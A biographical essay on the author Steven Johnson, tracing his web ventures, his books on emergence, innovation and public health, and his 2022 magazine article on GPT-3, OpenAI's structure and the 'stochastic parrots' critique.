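# Steven Johnson: from popular science author to Google Labs and NotebookLM

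## Education, web companies and early books

Steven Berlin Johnson (born 1968) is an American author of popular science and history who joined Google in the summer of 2022 and helped create the research tool NotebookLM. He has written 14 books and hosted the television series *How We Got to Now* and *Extra Life*. According to ASU+GSV Summit's *Steven Johnson*, he is Editorial Director of NotebookLM and Google Labs. Google Labs is the division that develops experimental AI products. NotebookLM answers questions using documents its user has chosen and cites the passages it used. It runs on a language model, a program that can write and answer questions because it has been trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words.

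Josh Woodward (2026) announced the tool's new name on 16 July in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. Johnson still works on the tool. In *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, Johnson (2026) described his team's latest project, which lets readers add ebooks they have bought to the tool's sources.

### Semiotics and English literature

Johnson grew up in Washington, D.C., and graduated from St. Albans School there in 1986. He then went to Brown University, where he took a bachelor's degree in 1990 in semiotics, the study of signs and how words, images and objects come to carry meaning. In The Harvard Crimson's *10 Questions With Steven Johnson* (2012), he called Brown's program effectively a media studies major with a heavy dose of twentieth-century French philosophy, in which students read advertising and popular entertainment as if they held a secret code. He also spent a lot of time at Brown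 thinking about how hypertext, text that branches by links, might exist in printed books, a few years before the web arrived.

He was also keen on computers, but he told The Harvard Crimson that his college friends were "all art kids" and had advised him not to show people his Macintosh programs.

After Brown, Johnson did graduate work in English literature at Columbia University. Robert Scholes, who had known him at Brown as an exceptional student with an ornate prose style, wrote in *Utopia through Software* (2002) that Johnson stopped short of the doctorate to help found an online magazine. He left with a master's degree, according to LitCharts' *Steven Johnson*.

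### FEED, Plastic.com and outside.in

Johnson and Stefanie Syman, two freelance writers in New York, launched the magazine FEED in May 1995, when very few publications existed only on the web. According to The Village Voice's *‘We’ve Sold Out the Eyeballs’*, they conceived it as a highbrow forum on the arts, media and technology, with web design to match. They were not aiming for profit, at least at first. Johnson told the paper that the idea was to keep it "cheap and lean until the content and the market matured". The novelist Sam Lipsyte was one of its editors, and HiLobrow's *Feedback (6)* credits FEED with helping to launch the careers of Clay Shirky, Ana Marie Cox, Joshua Micah Marshall and many others.

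Syman expected the magazine to become profitable in 2000. Instead, FEED joined the satirical site Suck.com that July in a new company called Automatic Media, after investment in internet companies had fallen sharply. MediaPost reported that Advance.net was a partner, that the web portal Lycos took a 25% stake, and that Lee deBoer, a former president of HBO International, would run the new company. The two magazines kept their own names and voices but shared an advertising sales force and technology.

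In January 2001 Automatic Media added Plastic.com, which Adweek described as a news-filter service and community site devoted to pop culture. Unpaid readers supplied the stories, so a staff of four could run it. The site won a Webby Award, but the company ran out of money in June 2001. Johnson told Salon (2001) that FEED was going into "a kind of suspended animation state", and he and Syman told readers they still believed web content could support itself. FEED never resumed publication, though its archives came back online in 2010. Plastic outlived the company under Carl Steadman, a co-founder of Suck.

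Johnson's next company was outside.in, a "hyperlocal" site he started with John Geraci in 2006 to gather news and blog posts about a single neighbourhood. AOL acquired it in 2011, according to Bookreporter's *Steven Johnson*. The site fitted his view, as he told The Harvard Crimson, that the internet is more useful in bigger cities because it helps people explore the place they live in as well as reach people far away. He said that the prediction many people made in 1995, that the internet would empty cities because anyone could work from anywhere, had proved "completely wrong-headed".

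### Three early books

While FEED was still running, Johnson published *Interface Culture* (1997). The book draws on Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who held that a medium shapes perception whatever its content. Johnson claimed that art and literature had shaped how people of earlier ages saw the world, and that the computer interface, the images and commands through which a person uses a machine, was now doing the same. On this view, interface designers belong in cultural history alongside novelists and painters. Early computers made users type cryptic instructions, and computers became popular once the Macintosh, and then Windows, offered a picture of a desktop with folders on it. According to Scholes, Johnson's explanation is that people are slow at serial calculation but very good at recognising patterns, so a visual screen lets the person and the computer each do what they do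 well.

*Emergence* (2001) is about how complex order arises from many simple parts following local rules, with nobody in charge. Johnson's best-known example is the ant colony, for which he drew on the biologist Deborah Gordon's fieldwork with harvester ants in Arizona. Some ants forage for seeds while others maintain the nest or carry out refuse, and the number in each job changes with conditions. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and no ant keeps count of the workers.

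Each ant relies on its meetings with other ants. When two ants touch antennae, each can detect by smell what work the other has been doing. If an ant meets many foragers in a short time, the colony probably has plenty of them, and the ant becomes more likely to switch to other work. If too many ants then stop foraging, meetings with foragers become rarer, and more ants take up foraging again. One ant's sample is small and often misleading, but across thousands of ants the errors largely cancel out, and the division of labour settles near what the colony needs. The mechanism depends on large numbers of ants meeting often by chance, and no ant needs to understand the colony as a whole.

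Johnson applies the same reasoning to cities. People decide where to live, shop and walk for their own reasons, and those decisions produce safe streets and districts that specialise in a trade or an art. He relies mainly on Jane Jacobs, a critic of urban planning who had borrowed the phrase "organized complexity" from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In this account, planners often do harm when they interfere with self-regulating patterns. His software examples are websites where each visitor's actions change what the next one finds. Readers of the technology forum Slashdot rate what they see, eBay buyers can check a seller's past deals, and Amazon recommends books based on earlier purchases. Plastic.com, which opened the year the book came out, was based on much the same principle.

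The analogy fits cities and websites less well than ant colonies. Natural selection gave ants their rules, and members of a colony have little to quarrel about. City residents have conflicting interests, and a neighbourhood may regulate itself by keeping some people out. On the website Slashdot, programmers decided who could rate a comment and how much a rating counted, so they controlled the system even though nobody directed users' conduct within it. Scholes, who admired the book, noted that Johnson presented a utopia of emergence as a possibility but left open whether people would move towards it.

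*Everything Bad Is Good for You* (2005) was more combative, and probably his most successful book. Johnson argued that popular culture outside books had grown steadily more demanding over the previous thirty years, and that it trained mental skills as important as the ones people use in reading. He named the trend the Sleeper Curve, after the Woody Allen film *Sleeper*, in which scientists of the future are astonished that people in the twentieth century didn't recognize the nutritional value of cream pies and hot fudge.

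Much of his evidence comes from analysing television programmes. He counted the separate storylines in an episode and found up to ten in series such as *ER* and *24*, compared with one or two in older dramas. He also found that newer programmes used fewer of what he called flashing arrows, the heavy hints in a script about what viewers should notice. He argued that even reality shows require viewers to keep track of shifting alliances among a dozen or more people. Video games, he argued, differ from novels in setting clear rewards and making the player explore and take decisions to reach them. To connect all this with the "smarter" of his subtitle, he pointed to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores that the researcher James Flynn had documented.

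The critic Steven Poole, reviewing the book in *The Guardian*, accepted that some popular culture had become more complex, but not that the complexity did people any good beyond preparing them for more complex popular culture. His objection identifies a weakness in Johnson's argument, because counting plot threads measures how complex a programme is, not how it affects viewers. A person who follows *24* with ease may have gained nothing but skill at following *24*. Johnson used rising IQ scores as evidence of a wider benefit, but Flynn's well-known study of American scores covered 1932 to 1978, so nearly all of the rise in it came before the thirty years that Johnson was describing, when something else was already raising scores. Johnson's claim that popular culture became more complex is much better supported than his claim that the complexity benefits people.

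### The search for a tool for thought

Alongside his companies and books, Johnson pursued a private interest in "tools for thought", the writer Howard Rheingold's name for software meant to help people remember, connect and develop ideas. In *Project Tailwind*, a newsletter post of May 2023, he traced this interest to his second year at Brown, when Apple had just introduced HyperCard, a Macintosh program that let ordinary users make electronic cards and link them. Johnson "lost countless hours" trying to build a dream system for his notes in it.

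Around 2002, Johnson began using a custom application made by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, and he then moved to a commercial program, DEVONthink. He filled it with his own writings and notes, plus a few thousand quotations from books he had read over a decade. In *Tool for Thought*, published in *The New York Times*, Johnson (2005) described how he used the program. While writing about how the brain interprets facial expressions, he would paste in a paragraph of his draft and ask for similar passages. The program returned quotations on the neural machinery of expression, the evolution of the smile, and the faces of chimpanzees. He would pick the chimpanzee quotation, which he had forgotten, ask for more like it, and continue this way until a larger idea took shape.

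The software used statistics on how often words appeared near one another and treated frequent neighbours as related, so a search for "dog" could also find a passage that contained only "canine". While researching London's sewers, work that led to *The Ghost Map* (2006), Johnson ran a search that included the word "sewage" several times. Because "waste" often occurs near "sewage", the program returned a passage on how vertebrates evolved bones by using the calcium waste from their cells. This set Johnson thinking about how complex systems, including cities and bodies, find uses for their waste, and he thought he might get a whole chapter out of the idea.

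In the essay, he asked whether he or the software deserved credit for the idea. He had supplied the connection but doubted that he would have made it unaided, so he called it a collaboration. He acknowledged that the results included false starts and red herrings. The program was also better at "x reminds me of y" than at cause and effect, so it suited books built around ideas more than books that tell a single story. It found passages for Johnson to read but could not compose an answer. This is one enthusiast's account, with no comparison to an ordinary search or to rereading old notes. Johnson kept using the program, and *Steven Johnson Writes about DEVONthink Again* (Eric Böhnisch-Volkmann, 2009), a post on the software maker's blog, quotes him on a later find. While he was researching Joseph Priestley's experiments with oxygen, the program turned up a passage by the biologist Lynn Margulis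 on oxygen as one of the planet's first pollution crises.

Johnson began writing a book by using DEVONthink to condense a folder of notes into one text document. He preferred to draft in Scrivener, a program that lets writers move sections of a manuscript around as separate blocks. In *The Architecture Of Ideas*, he called ordinary word processors "comically unsuited" to long and complex work. In the early 2010s he tried to give other people something like his own system. He helped launch Findings, a web app for exploring one's research notes, with Betaworks, a New York company that starts and invests in internet businesses. Findings later became part of Instapaper, a service for saving articles to read later.

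Johnson's simplest tool, which needed no special software, is what he calls a spark file, a single document for every stray idea, whether for an article, a company or a chapter. Mike Vardy, in *How I Use Evernote as a Spark File*, quotes Johnson's description of it as having "no organizing principle", only a chronological list. Johnson rereads the whole file every few months. Many of the entries have gone nowhere, but occasionally one fits a project that did not exist when he wrote it down. In a passage that Lifehacker Australia reprinted, he compared rereading the file to brainstorming "with past versions of yourself". By 2023 the file went back almost twenty years.

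## His case about innovation, public health and long-term decisions

Johnson used his reading about London's sewers in *The Ghost Map* (2006), the first of several books about how new ideas arise and how societies put them to use. In TED's *Steven Johnson wants to know how enlightenment happens* (2022), he said his subjects are connected by an interest in new ideas and the forces that enable or block them. Over time he gave more weight to the laws, agencies and campaigns an idea needs before it changes anyone's life.

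### The Broad Street outbreak

*The Ghost Map* tells how John Snow, a doctor and anaesthetist, and Henry Whitehead, a local clergyman, traced a cholera outbreak in Soho in 1854. About 500 people died within a few streets in ten days. Most doctors at the time blamed epidemics on miasma, foul air from rotting matter. Snow had argued since 1849 that cholera was a disease of the gut. He reasoned that its cause must enter by the mouth, multiply in the gut and leave in the victim's excrement, and that sewage in drinking water could carry it a long way.

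Snow tested his theory in South London, where two water companies had laid pipes along the same streets. Lambeth had moved its intake up the Thames to cleaner water, while Southwark and Vauxhall still supplied water contaminated with sewage. Snow went door to door to find out which company served the houses where people had died. Over seven weeks, 1,263 people died in the 40,046 houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, or 315 for every 10,000 houses. In Lambeth's 26,107 houses, 98 people died, or 37 for every 10,000. Neighbours breathed the same air whichever company they used, so miasma could not easily explain a difference of more than eight to one.

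Snow broke off this work to investigate Soho. Because the outbreak was sudden and local, he suspected a single bad well and went straight to the street pumps. On 5 September he obtained a list of 83 deaths, nearly all close to the pump in Broad Street. Only ten of the dead had lived clearly nearer to another pump. Five of those ten came from families who preferred the Broad Street water, and three were children who went to school near the Broad Street pump. Among those who had lived near that pump, Snow learned of 61 who had drunk from it. He presented his findings to the parish's Board of Guardians on 7 September, and the pump's handle was removed the next day.

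The people who escaped cholera were also evidence, as Shapin (2006) explained in *Sick City*, a review of Johnson's book. A crowded workhouse near the pump had its own well and hardly any cholera. The seventy workers at a Broad Street brewery drank mainly malt liquor, and none of them died. Snow thought his "most conclusive" case was a widow in Hampstead, miles away, who had once lived in Soho and still liked the taste of the Broad Street water. She got some on 31 August and shared it with a visiting niece from Islington, and both women died of cholera.

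Whitehead at first doubted Snow's theory. In April 1855 he learned that a baby at 40 Broad Street had fallen ill just before the outbreak, and that her mother had washed the soiled nappies and poured the water down the house drain. The drain ran a few feet from the well. Excavation showed that the brickwork of both had decayed, so waste could seep from the drain into the well. In a review for *The Spectator*, Gould explained that Whitehead matters to Johnson because he was an expert only in local knowledge. Johnson took Whitehead's partnership with Snow as a model of the thinking that very large cities need. Frerichs (2007), in a review also titled *The Ghost Map*, praised Johnson for crediting Whitehead but noted that he scarcely mentions William Farr. That is odd in a story about collaboration, because Snow relied on the weekly records of deaths that Farr kept as a government statistician.

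The book takes its title from Snow's map of the outbreak, which marks each death with a black bar. Johnson told TED that the map convinced people that cholera came from water. Historians had already disputed accounts of this kind. *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* (Brody et al., 2000) points out that Snow first exhibited a map on 4 December, almost three months after the pump handle was removed, and had not mentioned one to the parish. His theory led him to the pump, and he drew the map later to illustrate his findings.

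Edmund Cooper, an engineer for the sewer commission, also mapped the deaths in September 1854, to find out whether sewer gas was to blame. He concluded that it was not, and he saw nothing remarkable about the pump. Edmund Parkes, a respected authority on cholera, studied Snow's own map and thought that deaths scattered in a rough circle looked more like the effect of bad air. The map seems to have persuaded few people who did not already accept Snow's theory. *Our sense of Snow* (McLeod, 2000) questioned the popular story that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak, since deaths were already falling by then.

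Johnson knew that Snow did not win the argument at once. The national Board of Health rejected the water theory, and in the book Johnson calls its reasoning "circular argumentation at its most devious". Shapin was more forgiving, because scientists often try to save a theory that has long seemed well supported. He added that London's great sanitary reforms owed a lot to the wrong theory. In the hot summer of 1858 the stench of the Thames drove politicians out of Parliament, and fear of miasma finally got Joseph Bazalgette's sewers built, which carried the city's waste downstream, far from its drinking water. According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022), the reformers also had a strong incentive to reject water as the source of cholera, because they had led the building of earlier sewers that emptied into the Thames.

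Johnson closes the book by comparing cholera with the dangers of his own time. Huffstetler (2026), in *The Ghost Map*, a review written after the COVID-19 pandemic, admired the storytelling but found those comparisons dated.

### The adjacent possible and the slow hunch

In *Where Good Ideas Come From* (2010), Johnson turned from one discovery to a general theory of innovation. He argues that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, not sudden insights by a lone genius, so they arise most often where people from different fields mix. He describes seven patterns, including useful errors, chance connections and "exaptation", a biologist's word for using something for a purpose it did not evolve to serve.

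The first pattern is the adjacent possible, a term he took from the complexity scientist Stuart Kauffman for all the changes a system could make next, given its present state. In *Welcome to Steven Johnson’s newsletter, Adjacent Possible*, Johnson compares it to a chessboard in the middle of a game, when the rules allow a limited number of moves and exclude far more. No one in 1650, however clever, could have invented a microwave oven, because too many of the things it depends on did not exist. Each new invention makes others possible.

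Johnson's favourite example is Johannes Gutenberg's printing press. Gutenberg had worked out how to cast metal type and make an ink that would set properly on paper, but he still needed a way to press the type against the paper. He adapted the screw press, which winemakers had used on grapes for a thousand years or more, and this gave him the last part he needed. Johnson told TED that the idea came to Gutenberg when he took time off to drink wine at a vineyard. Few documents about Gutenberg's life survive, and no reliable one records such a visit, though his combination of old parts is better attested. The anecdote also fits poorly with Johnson's argument, since it gives Gutenberg the kind of sudden insight that Johnson says is rare.

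Johnson uses the term "slow hunch" for an idea that develops over years and is completed by contact with other ideas. Snow's theory of cholera, which took 23 years and drew partly on knowledge from another branch of medicine, fits the definition well. He first saw the disease in 1831 as an apprentice, and apparently did not question the usual explanation, bad air, until 1848. By then he was studying gases for his work as an anaesthetist, and he knew that they thin out quickly with distance, which made it hard to see how one source of bad air could poison a whole district. He also noticed that sewer workers, who breathed the worst air in London, caught cholera no more often than anyone else. He published his theory in 1849 but did not have his strongest evidence, the comparison of the two water companies, until 1854.

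If ideas grow by combination, it matters where people meet. Johnson gives much of the credit for the Enlightenment to coffeehouses, where people with varied interests talked without a fixed purpose, and he traces insurance, magazine publishing and the stock market to them. He adds, half-seriously, that Europeans had drunk beer all day until then. *The Adjacent Possible* (Wei, 2010) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which Johnson also complains that patents, trade secrets and secret laboratories are meant to encourage innovation but do so by "building walls between ideas".

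At the end of the book, Johnson surveys hundreds of innovations since the Renaissance, sorting them by whether an individual or a network produced them and whether the inventors meant to profit. He concludes that networks working outside the market have been especially productive. This is his answer to the usual defence of patents, that fewer people would pay for research if anyone could copy the results. But he chose and sorted the innovations himself, and he included only successes. The survey therefore can't show how many lively, well-connected groups produced nothing, or how many inventions would never have been made without a company to sell them.

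*The Economist* ranked *Where Good Ideas Come From* among the best books of 2010. The Daily Beast's reviewer found it compelling but remarked that nobody should be able to answer such a question in 246 pages.

### From the printing press to the telescope

*How We Got to Now* (2014), a book and a six-part television series for PBS and BBC Two, traces the later history of inventions. Johnson describes a "hummingbird effect", in which a change in one field sets off an unintended change in another. The name comes from an example in evolution. Flowers and insects evolved together around nectar, and hummingbirds then evolved an unusual way of flying that let them feed on it too.

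One of his chains starts with Gutenberg. Printing made books cheaper and more common, so more people tried to read. Many discovered that they could not focus on small letters up close, a defect that had hardly mattered in farm work. They wanted spectacles, which Italian craftsmen had been making since the late thirteenth century. As the spectacle trade spread across Europe, so did lenses and people skilled at grinding them. Around 1600, Dutch spectacle makers began placing one lens behind another, which produced the microscope and the telescope. Galileo used a telescope in 1610 to discover moons circling Jupiter. Robert Hooke used a microscope to draw the tiny compartments in cork that he named cells, and published the drawing in 1665.

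Nobody planned this sequence. Each step makes sense, but it is harder to say how much each one contributed. People in Italian cities were buying spectacles before Gutenberg printed anything, and the telescope came about 150 years after his press. Printing probably enlarged the market for lenses, but there was plenty of time for other causes to contribute. The chain is good evidence that an invention can affect fields far from its own, but weaker evidence that the telescope depended on the press.

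### Peer networks and the question of power

Two years before the series, Johnson had drawn a political programme from his ideas about networks. In *Future Perfect* (2012) he proposed "peer progressivism", the view that governments should stay large and ambitious but rely more on networks of equals and less on orders from the top. His examples include 311, the telephone line on which New Yorkers report potholes and other problems, and participatory budgeting in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents help decide how to spend public money. He also noted that Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects, was on course to raise more in 2012 than the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts. He wanted to keep the endowment, but asked how it could become more like Kickstarter.

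Evgeny Morozov, a writer known for attacking technological optimism, strongly criticised the book in *Why Social Movements Should Ignore Social Media*, a New Republic essay that MIT Center for Civic Media (2013) called a powerful critique. He accused Johnson of "Internet-centrism", the belief that the internet holds a general lesson about how to organise society. He argued that 311 worked because Mayor Michael Bloomberg had centralised the city's help lines, replacing more than forty call centres with one number.

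Morozov's more serious objection was about power. Better information can help to fix a pothole, but many political problems arise because people want incompatible things, so they have to bargain or one side has to win. Participatory budgeting takes power from officials and developers, who resist. Johnson admired the decentralised system in Porto Alegre, but Morozov argued that it succeeded because the Workers' Party, a disciplined and centralised party that governed the city from 1989 to 2004, made it a flagship policy and pushed it through.

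Johnson and Morozov then debated the matter in *Up for Debate*. Johnson quoted his own chapter on 311, which calls the service a hybrid and says that some control from the top may be inevitable. He wrote that he had never claimed that networks always do better than hierarchies, and that about 90 percent of his published work on networks concerned the time before computers. He said he would have made the same argument if nobody had invented the internet. But he accepted that the book contains very little about struggle or conflict, and called this an important criticism.

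Morozov replied that New Yorkers had been phoning in complaints long before 311, so the new element was the single central service, not the crowd's participation. He also said Johnson had ignored scholars, including Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, who had worked out ways to combine government with decentralised problem-solving in the 1990s. He agreed with Johnson that Johnson had been making the same argument for more than a decade, though he did not mean it as praise. He quoted Johnson's speaking agent, who had told *New York* magazine that Johnson slanted his material towards innovation after conversations with clients.

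The agent's remark bears on Johnson's motives, not on whether he was right. On 311, Johnson's quotation shows that Morozov was wrong to call him "completely blind" to centralisation, but Morozov's account of what had changed was better than Johnson's. Oliver Burkeman was kinder in *The Guardian*, treating the book as an often inspiring sketch of possibilities rather than a detailed policy. But even a sketch of political reform needs to discuss the people who will oppose it, and Johnson had admitted that his discussion of them was thin.

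### Milk and the doubling of life expectancy

*Extra Life* (2021) contains much more conflict. Johnson wrote the book alongside a four-part PBS series that he presented with the historian David Olusoga. It covers how human life expectancy doubled in about a century. Johnson argues that people owe those extra years to public institutions and activists as well as to scientists.

Johnson's best example is milk. Nineteenth-century cities grew faster than their supply systems, and without mechanical refrigeration, milk was often contaminated by the time children drank it. Johnson told TED that in the 1850s about half of all recorded deaths in New York City were of children under five, and that bad milk killed many of them. Louis Pasteur developed pasteurisation, which kills microbes with heat, in the mid-1860s, but it became standard for milk in the United States only around 1915, after reformers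 had campaigned for it against opposition and legislators had required it. Johnson counts the agencies that enforce such rules, including what became the Food and Drug Administration, as innovations too. He said people overlook them because they are not "a flashy startup or a cool new gadget".

The history of milk shows that a discovery can exist for decades without saving many lives. But one case cannot show how much of the overall gain came from institutions and how much from science, wages or food. These causes are hard to separate because each made the others more effective. Institutions can also hinder progress, as the Board of Health did when it dismissed Snow. Johnson's position allows for this, since he told TED that societies can repeat such successes if they listen to science and build institutions that respond to what people need.

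He also said that the eradication of smallpox is hard to turn into a gripping story because thousands of people contributed to it. That may be why *The Ghost Map*, which follows a doctor and a clergyman, is easier to remember than the argument of *Extra Life*.

### Choosing with the long term in view

*Farsighted* (2018) is about people who must choose before they can know the results. Johnson thought popular books on decisions had paid too much attention to snap judgments and too little to choices that take months to make and have effects for decades. He divides these longer choices into three stages.

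The first is mapping, in which a group gathers as many views, facts and options as it can, including options nobody had thought of at the start. It does not yet look for agreement. The second is prediction. The group may write different stories about how events could unfold, or appoint a "red team" to attack the plan from an opponent's point of view. It may also hold a "premortem", a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein in which people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why.

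The last stage is the decision itself, and Johnson suggests scoring the options. One method adds up how well each option serves the group's goals. Another lists what could go wrong with each option and multiplies each harm by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as much as a 50 percent chance of losing 20. The expected loss is ten lives in both cases. Johnson considers this an advantage because it makes people consider "the highly unlikely catastrophe" that they would otherwise dismiss. However, the scores depend on the probabilities, which are largely guesses for events that have rarely or never happened.

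His main success story is the American raid of May 2011 that killed Osama bin Laden. Intelligence officers had found a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but could not confirm who lived there. Officials weighed bombing the compound against sending in troops, and had analysts from outside the original team challenge the evidence. Planners also prepared for things to go wrong, and when one helicopter crashed at the compound, the troops left with the help of a reserve aircraft. For contrast, Johnson describes the Collect Pond, once a source of fresh water in lower Manhattan, which New Yorkers polluted and then filled in. They built on the land, and it became one of the city's worst slums.

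Johnson chose the raid and the pond knowing how each had turned out. Luck also affects outcomes, so these two cases cannot establish that his method works. He says his techniques help people avoid stupid choices, but does not claim that they are infallible. Adam Grant, who reviewed the book for *The New York Times*, liked it for offering no easy formulas. David Shaywitz, in *The Wall Street Journal*, thought it became weaker when Johnson turned to decisions on a global scale, with climate change as his example. Morozov had raised a similar difficulty. The officials who planned the raid shared a goal and answered to one president, while governments negotiating over the climate have different interests and no common superior.

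Johnson has also presented his ideas in podcasts, as host of *American Innovations* from 2018 and of *The TED Interview* from 2022. In his newsletter he described himself as an optimist by nature, but wrote that he was working on projects about "cases where well-intentioned innovation went awry". *The Infernal Machine* (2024), which won an Edgar Award, is about one such case. Alfred Nobel developed dynamite as a safer explosive for mining and construction, and anarchists made bombs with it. Johnson follows the anarchists and the New York detectives who learned to track them down. His newsletter's two guiding questions are where good ideas come from, which he had been answering since at least 2010, and "how can we keep those ideas from turning against us?"

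## The 2022 article on GPT-3, its critics and the offer from Google

Johnson had long asked both questions as a contributing writer for *The New York Times Magazine*. In 2015 he examined the "creative apocalypse" that many had predicted for artists in the digital age and concluded, according to KCRW's summary, that things were not that bad. *The Living Century* (2021) presented the argument of *Extra Life* to the magazine's readers.

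The closest forerunner of Johnson's article on GPT-3 was *Beyond the Bitcoin Bubble* (2018), and he called the new article "a sequel of sorts" in *The Writing On The Wall*, the newsletter post that announced it. The 2018 article argued in about 9,000 words that blockchains, shared records that many computers keep without a central owner, could help to decentralise the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) thought it a very good explanation of an esoteric subject, but David Rosenthal was scathing about it in *Magical Thinking At The New York Times* (2018). Blockchains have not loosened the hold of the big internet companies, so readers had some reason to be wary when Johnson took up another heavily promoted technology four years later.

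### From the organisation chart to the model

The article began as a story about corporate structure. In the summer of 2021, Johnson saw an interview with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 the year before. Brockman mentioned that OpenAI was becoming a hybrid of nonprofit and business. Johnson thought that nobody knew about this change, although everybody knew about GPT-3. He recalled in Freethink's May 2025 interview *Google AI exec* that he offered the Magazine a piece about "the org chart" and was surprised when the editors agreed.

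He felt he should at least know how the model worked, and he got access to it in October 2021. The experience reminded him of first seeing the web in 1993 or 1994. He decided to write mainly about computers and language while still covering the company's structure, and he worked on the piece for about seven months.

### The missing word

*A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* came out on 15 April 2022 and ran to almost ten thousand words. It opens with the reader sitting by the fire with a magazine article whose writer has left out the last word of the first paragraph. The missing word, "paragraph", comes to mind at once. Johnson then lists what a person needs to know to supply it: spelling and syntax, what words mean and how they relate, and even that magazine editors rarely drop a word by accident.

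GPT-3 learned from the same game. The program is a neural network, which consists of many simple units connected in layers. During training, it predicts the next word of a passage and compares its prediction with the real word. It then adjusts the connections so that the right word becomes slightly more probable next time. The early predictions are nonsense. The program repeats the process an enormous number of times, using about 700 gigabytes of text from the web and digitised books, on a supercomputer in Iowa with 285,000 processor cores. To write, the trained model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

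This produced skills that nobody had planned. OpenAI had not deliberately included computer code in the training text, but GPT-3 learned to write software from the many web pages that contain programs and descriptions of what they do. It could also draft leases and licensing agreements. Johnson expected such models to change how people search for information within a few years, because people could ask a question in plain English and get a written answer instead of a list of links. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes his prediction that customer service "could be utterly transformed".

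Johnson put one of his most telling comparisons in the newsletter rather than the article. John Seabrook of *The New Yorker* had given GPT-2, the previous model, the opening of the magazine's old profile of Ernest Hemingway and asked it to continue. GPT-2 gave Hemingway a red beard and put a puddle of red gravy in his front yard. Given the same opening, GPT-3 described him eating breakfast at the Algonquin Hotel, working at his publisher's offices and ending the evening at the Stork Club. Johnson presumed that GPT-3 had made up those details. A single prompt is a small test, but GPT-3's version is plainly more coherent, which also makes any invented details easier to mistake for fact.

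### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Johnson gave the sceptics a good deal of space. In a 2021 paper with two co-authors, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had argued that language models are "stochastic parrots", which use probabilities to remix sentences that people wrote without grasping the ideas in them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made a similar objection. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that understanding language requires understanding the world, which a machine exposed only to language can't do.

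On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suggested that statistics, with enough data, could function as understanding. He tested Google's own model, LaMDA, with questions about invented situations. Johnson tried a similar exercise on GPT-3 and found gaps in the result, but also a coherent story. According to Carmona (2023), a Spanish summary with the same title as the article, he also asked GPT-3 to compare a dolphin with the music of Brian Eno, because the model was unlikely to find such an essay on the web to paraphrase. GPT-3 answered in half a second. Parts of the answer were absurd, but the rest impressed Johnson. The test rules out copying from a single source but not parroting, because a program could also produce such an essay by splicing what people have written about dolphins with what they have written about Eno.

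Johnson's interest in whether a language model can understand goes back to *Emergence*. If an ant colony can organise its work though no ant understands the whole, perhaps understanding can arise from many small adjustments in a network. Johnson wrote that some people thought higher-level understanding was emerging in the deep layers and others thought that guessing missing words could never produce it, "but no one really knows".

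Johnson considered trust a more heated subject than understanding. GPT-3 could produce racist language, conspiracy theories and medical advice that might kill someone, and he blamed the training data. A model needs so much text that its makers have to scrape the web, which he called "a representative picture of our collective mental state as a species". The training data explains GPT-3's prejudice better than its errors. Language models are prone to hallucination, or presenting false statements as fact. Even a model trained only on accurate books could join true details into a false sentence, so GPT-3 could have invented Hemingway's breakfast without learning from an unreliable website.

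### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI had begun to correct its model by training it further on texts chosen to reflect particular values. "We've never had to teach values to our machines before," Johnson wrote. Somebody has to choose those values, which brought him back to the story he had pitched.

The idea for OpenAI took shape at a private dinner in Silicon Valley in July 2015. Brockman, Sam Altman and others worried about artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most kinds of thinking. They feared that whoever built it would gain enormous power. That December they announced a nonprofit that would work for humanity and share its research openly. But the computing cost far more than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors, who came to include Microsoft, could earn returns up to a cap, and anything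 above it would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI also became less open. It at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous, and it required outside developers to pass a safety review before using GPT-3. Critics accused the company of adopting the habits of Google and Microsoft. Altman and his colleague Mira Murati replied that releasing the technology gradually was safer than releasing it suddenly. OpenAI banned the use of its models for spam, lending decisions or political influence, and Carmona reports that by 2022 a fifth of the organisation worked on keeping its technology in line with human interests.

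Altman told Johnson that people should decide collectively how to govern such systems, but OpenAI had not explained how they would do it. Johnson suspected that a few people in Silicon Valley would end up deciding for everyone, as they had with social media. He considered government rules and Marcus's suggestion of an international effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Open-source projects came closest to the peer networks he had championed in *Future Perfect*. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had already released a model, but it was much weaker than GPT-3. Morozov's old complaint that Johnson neglected power applies here too, since a network of equals can't do much without the computers, though this time Johnson raised the difficulty himself.

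### Bender's reply

Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, published her answer, *On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed*, on 2 May 2022. The advice follows from a distinction she makes throughout her work between form and meaning. Form is the sequence of words, which is all that a model like GPT-3 has to learn from. Meaning connects the words to what a speaker intends and to things outside language.

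She and Alexander Koller had illustrated the difference in 2020 with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

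If Bender is right, being impressed by fluent text is poor evidence of a mind behind it, because readers imagine one out of habit. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023) she told a hospital audience that language models only mimic the use of language, absorb and amplify bias, and are "misleadingly fluent". Her criticism is damaging to Johnson's method because he mostly typed in prompts and judged the answers by how they struck him. He ended the article by likening GPT-3 to "a kind of child prodigy" and saying that he had never had such an experience with a machine.

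Her 2021 paper with Gebru also contradicts Johnson's claim that the web is representative. In it, she and Gebru pointed out that the web contains too much writing by young people and people in rich countries, and that filtering can skew the sample further. Companies decide what to collect and what to leave out, so a model's prejudices come partly from those decisions and not only from humanity as a whole.

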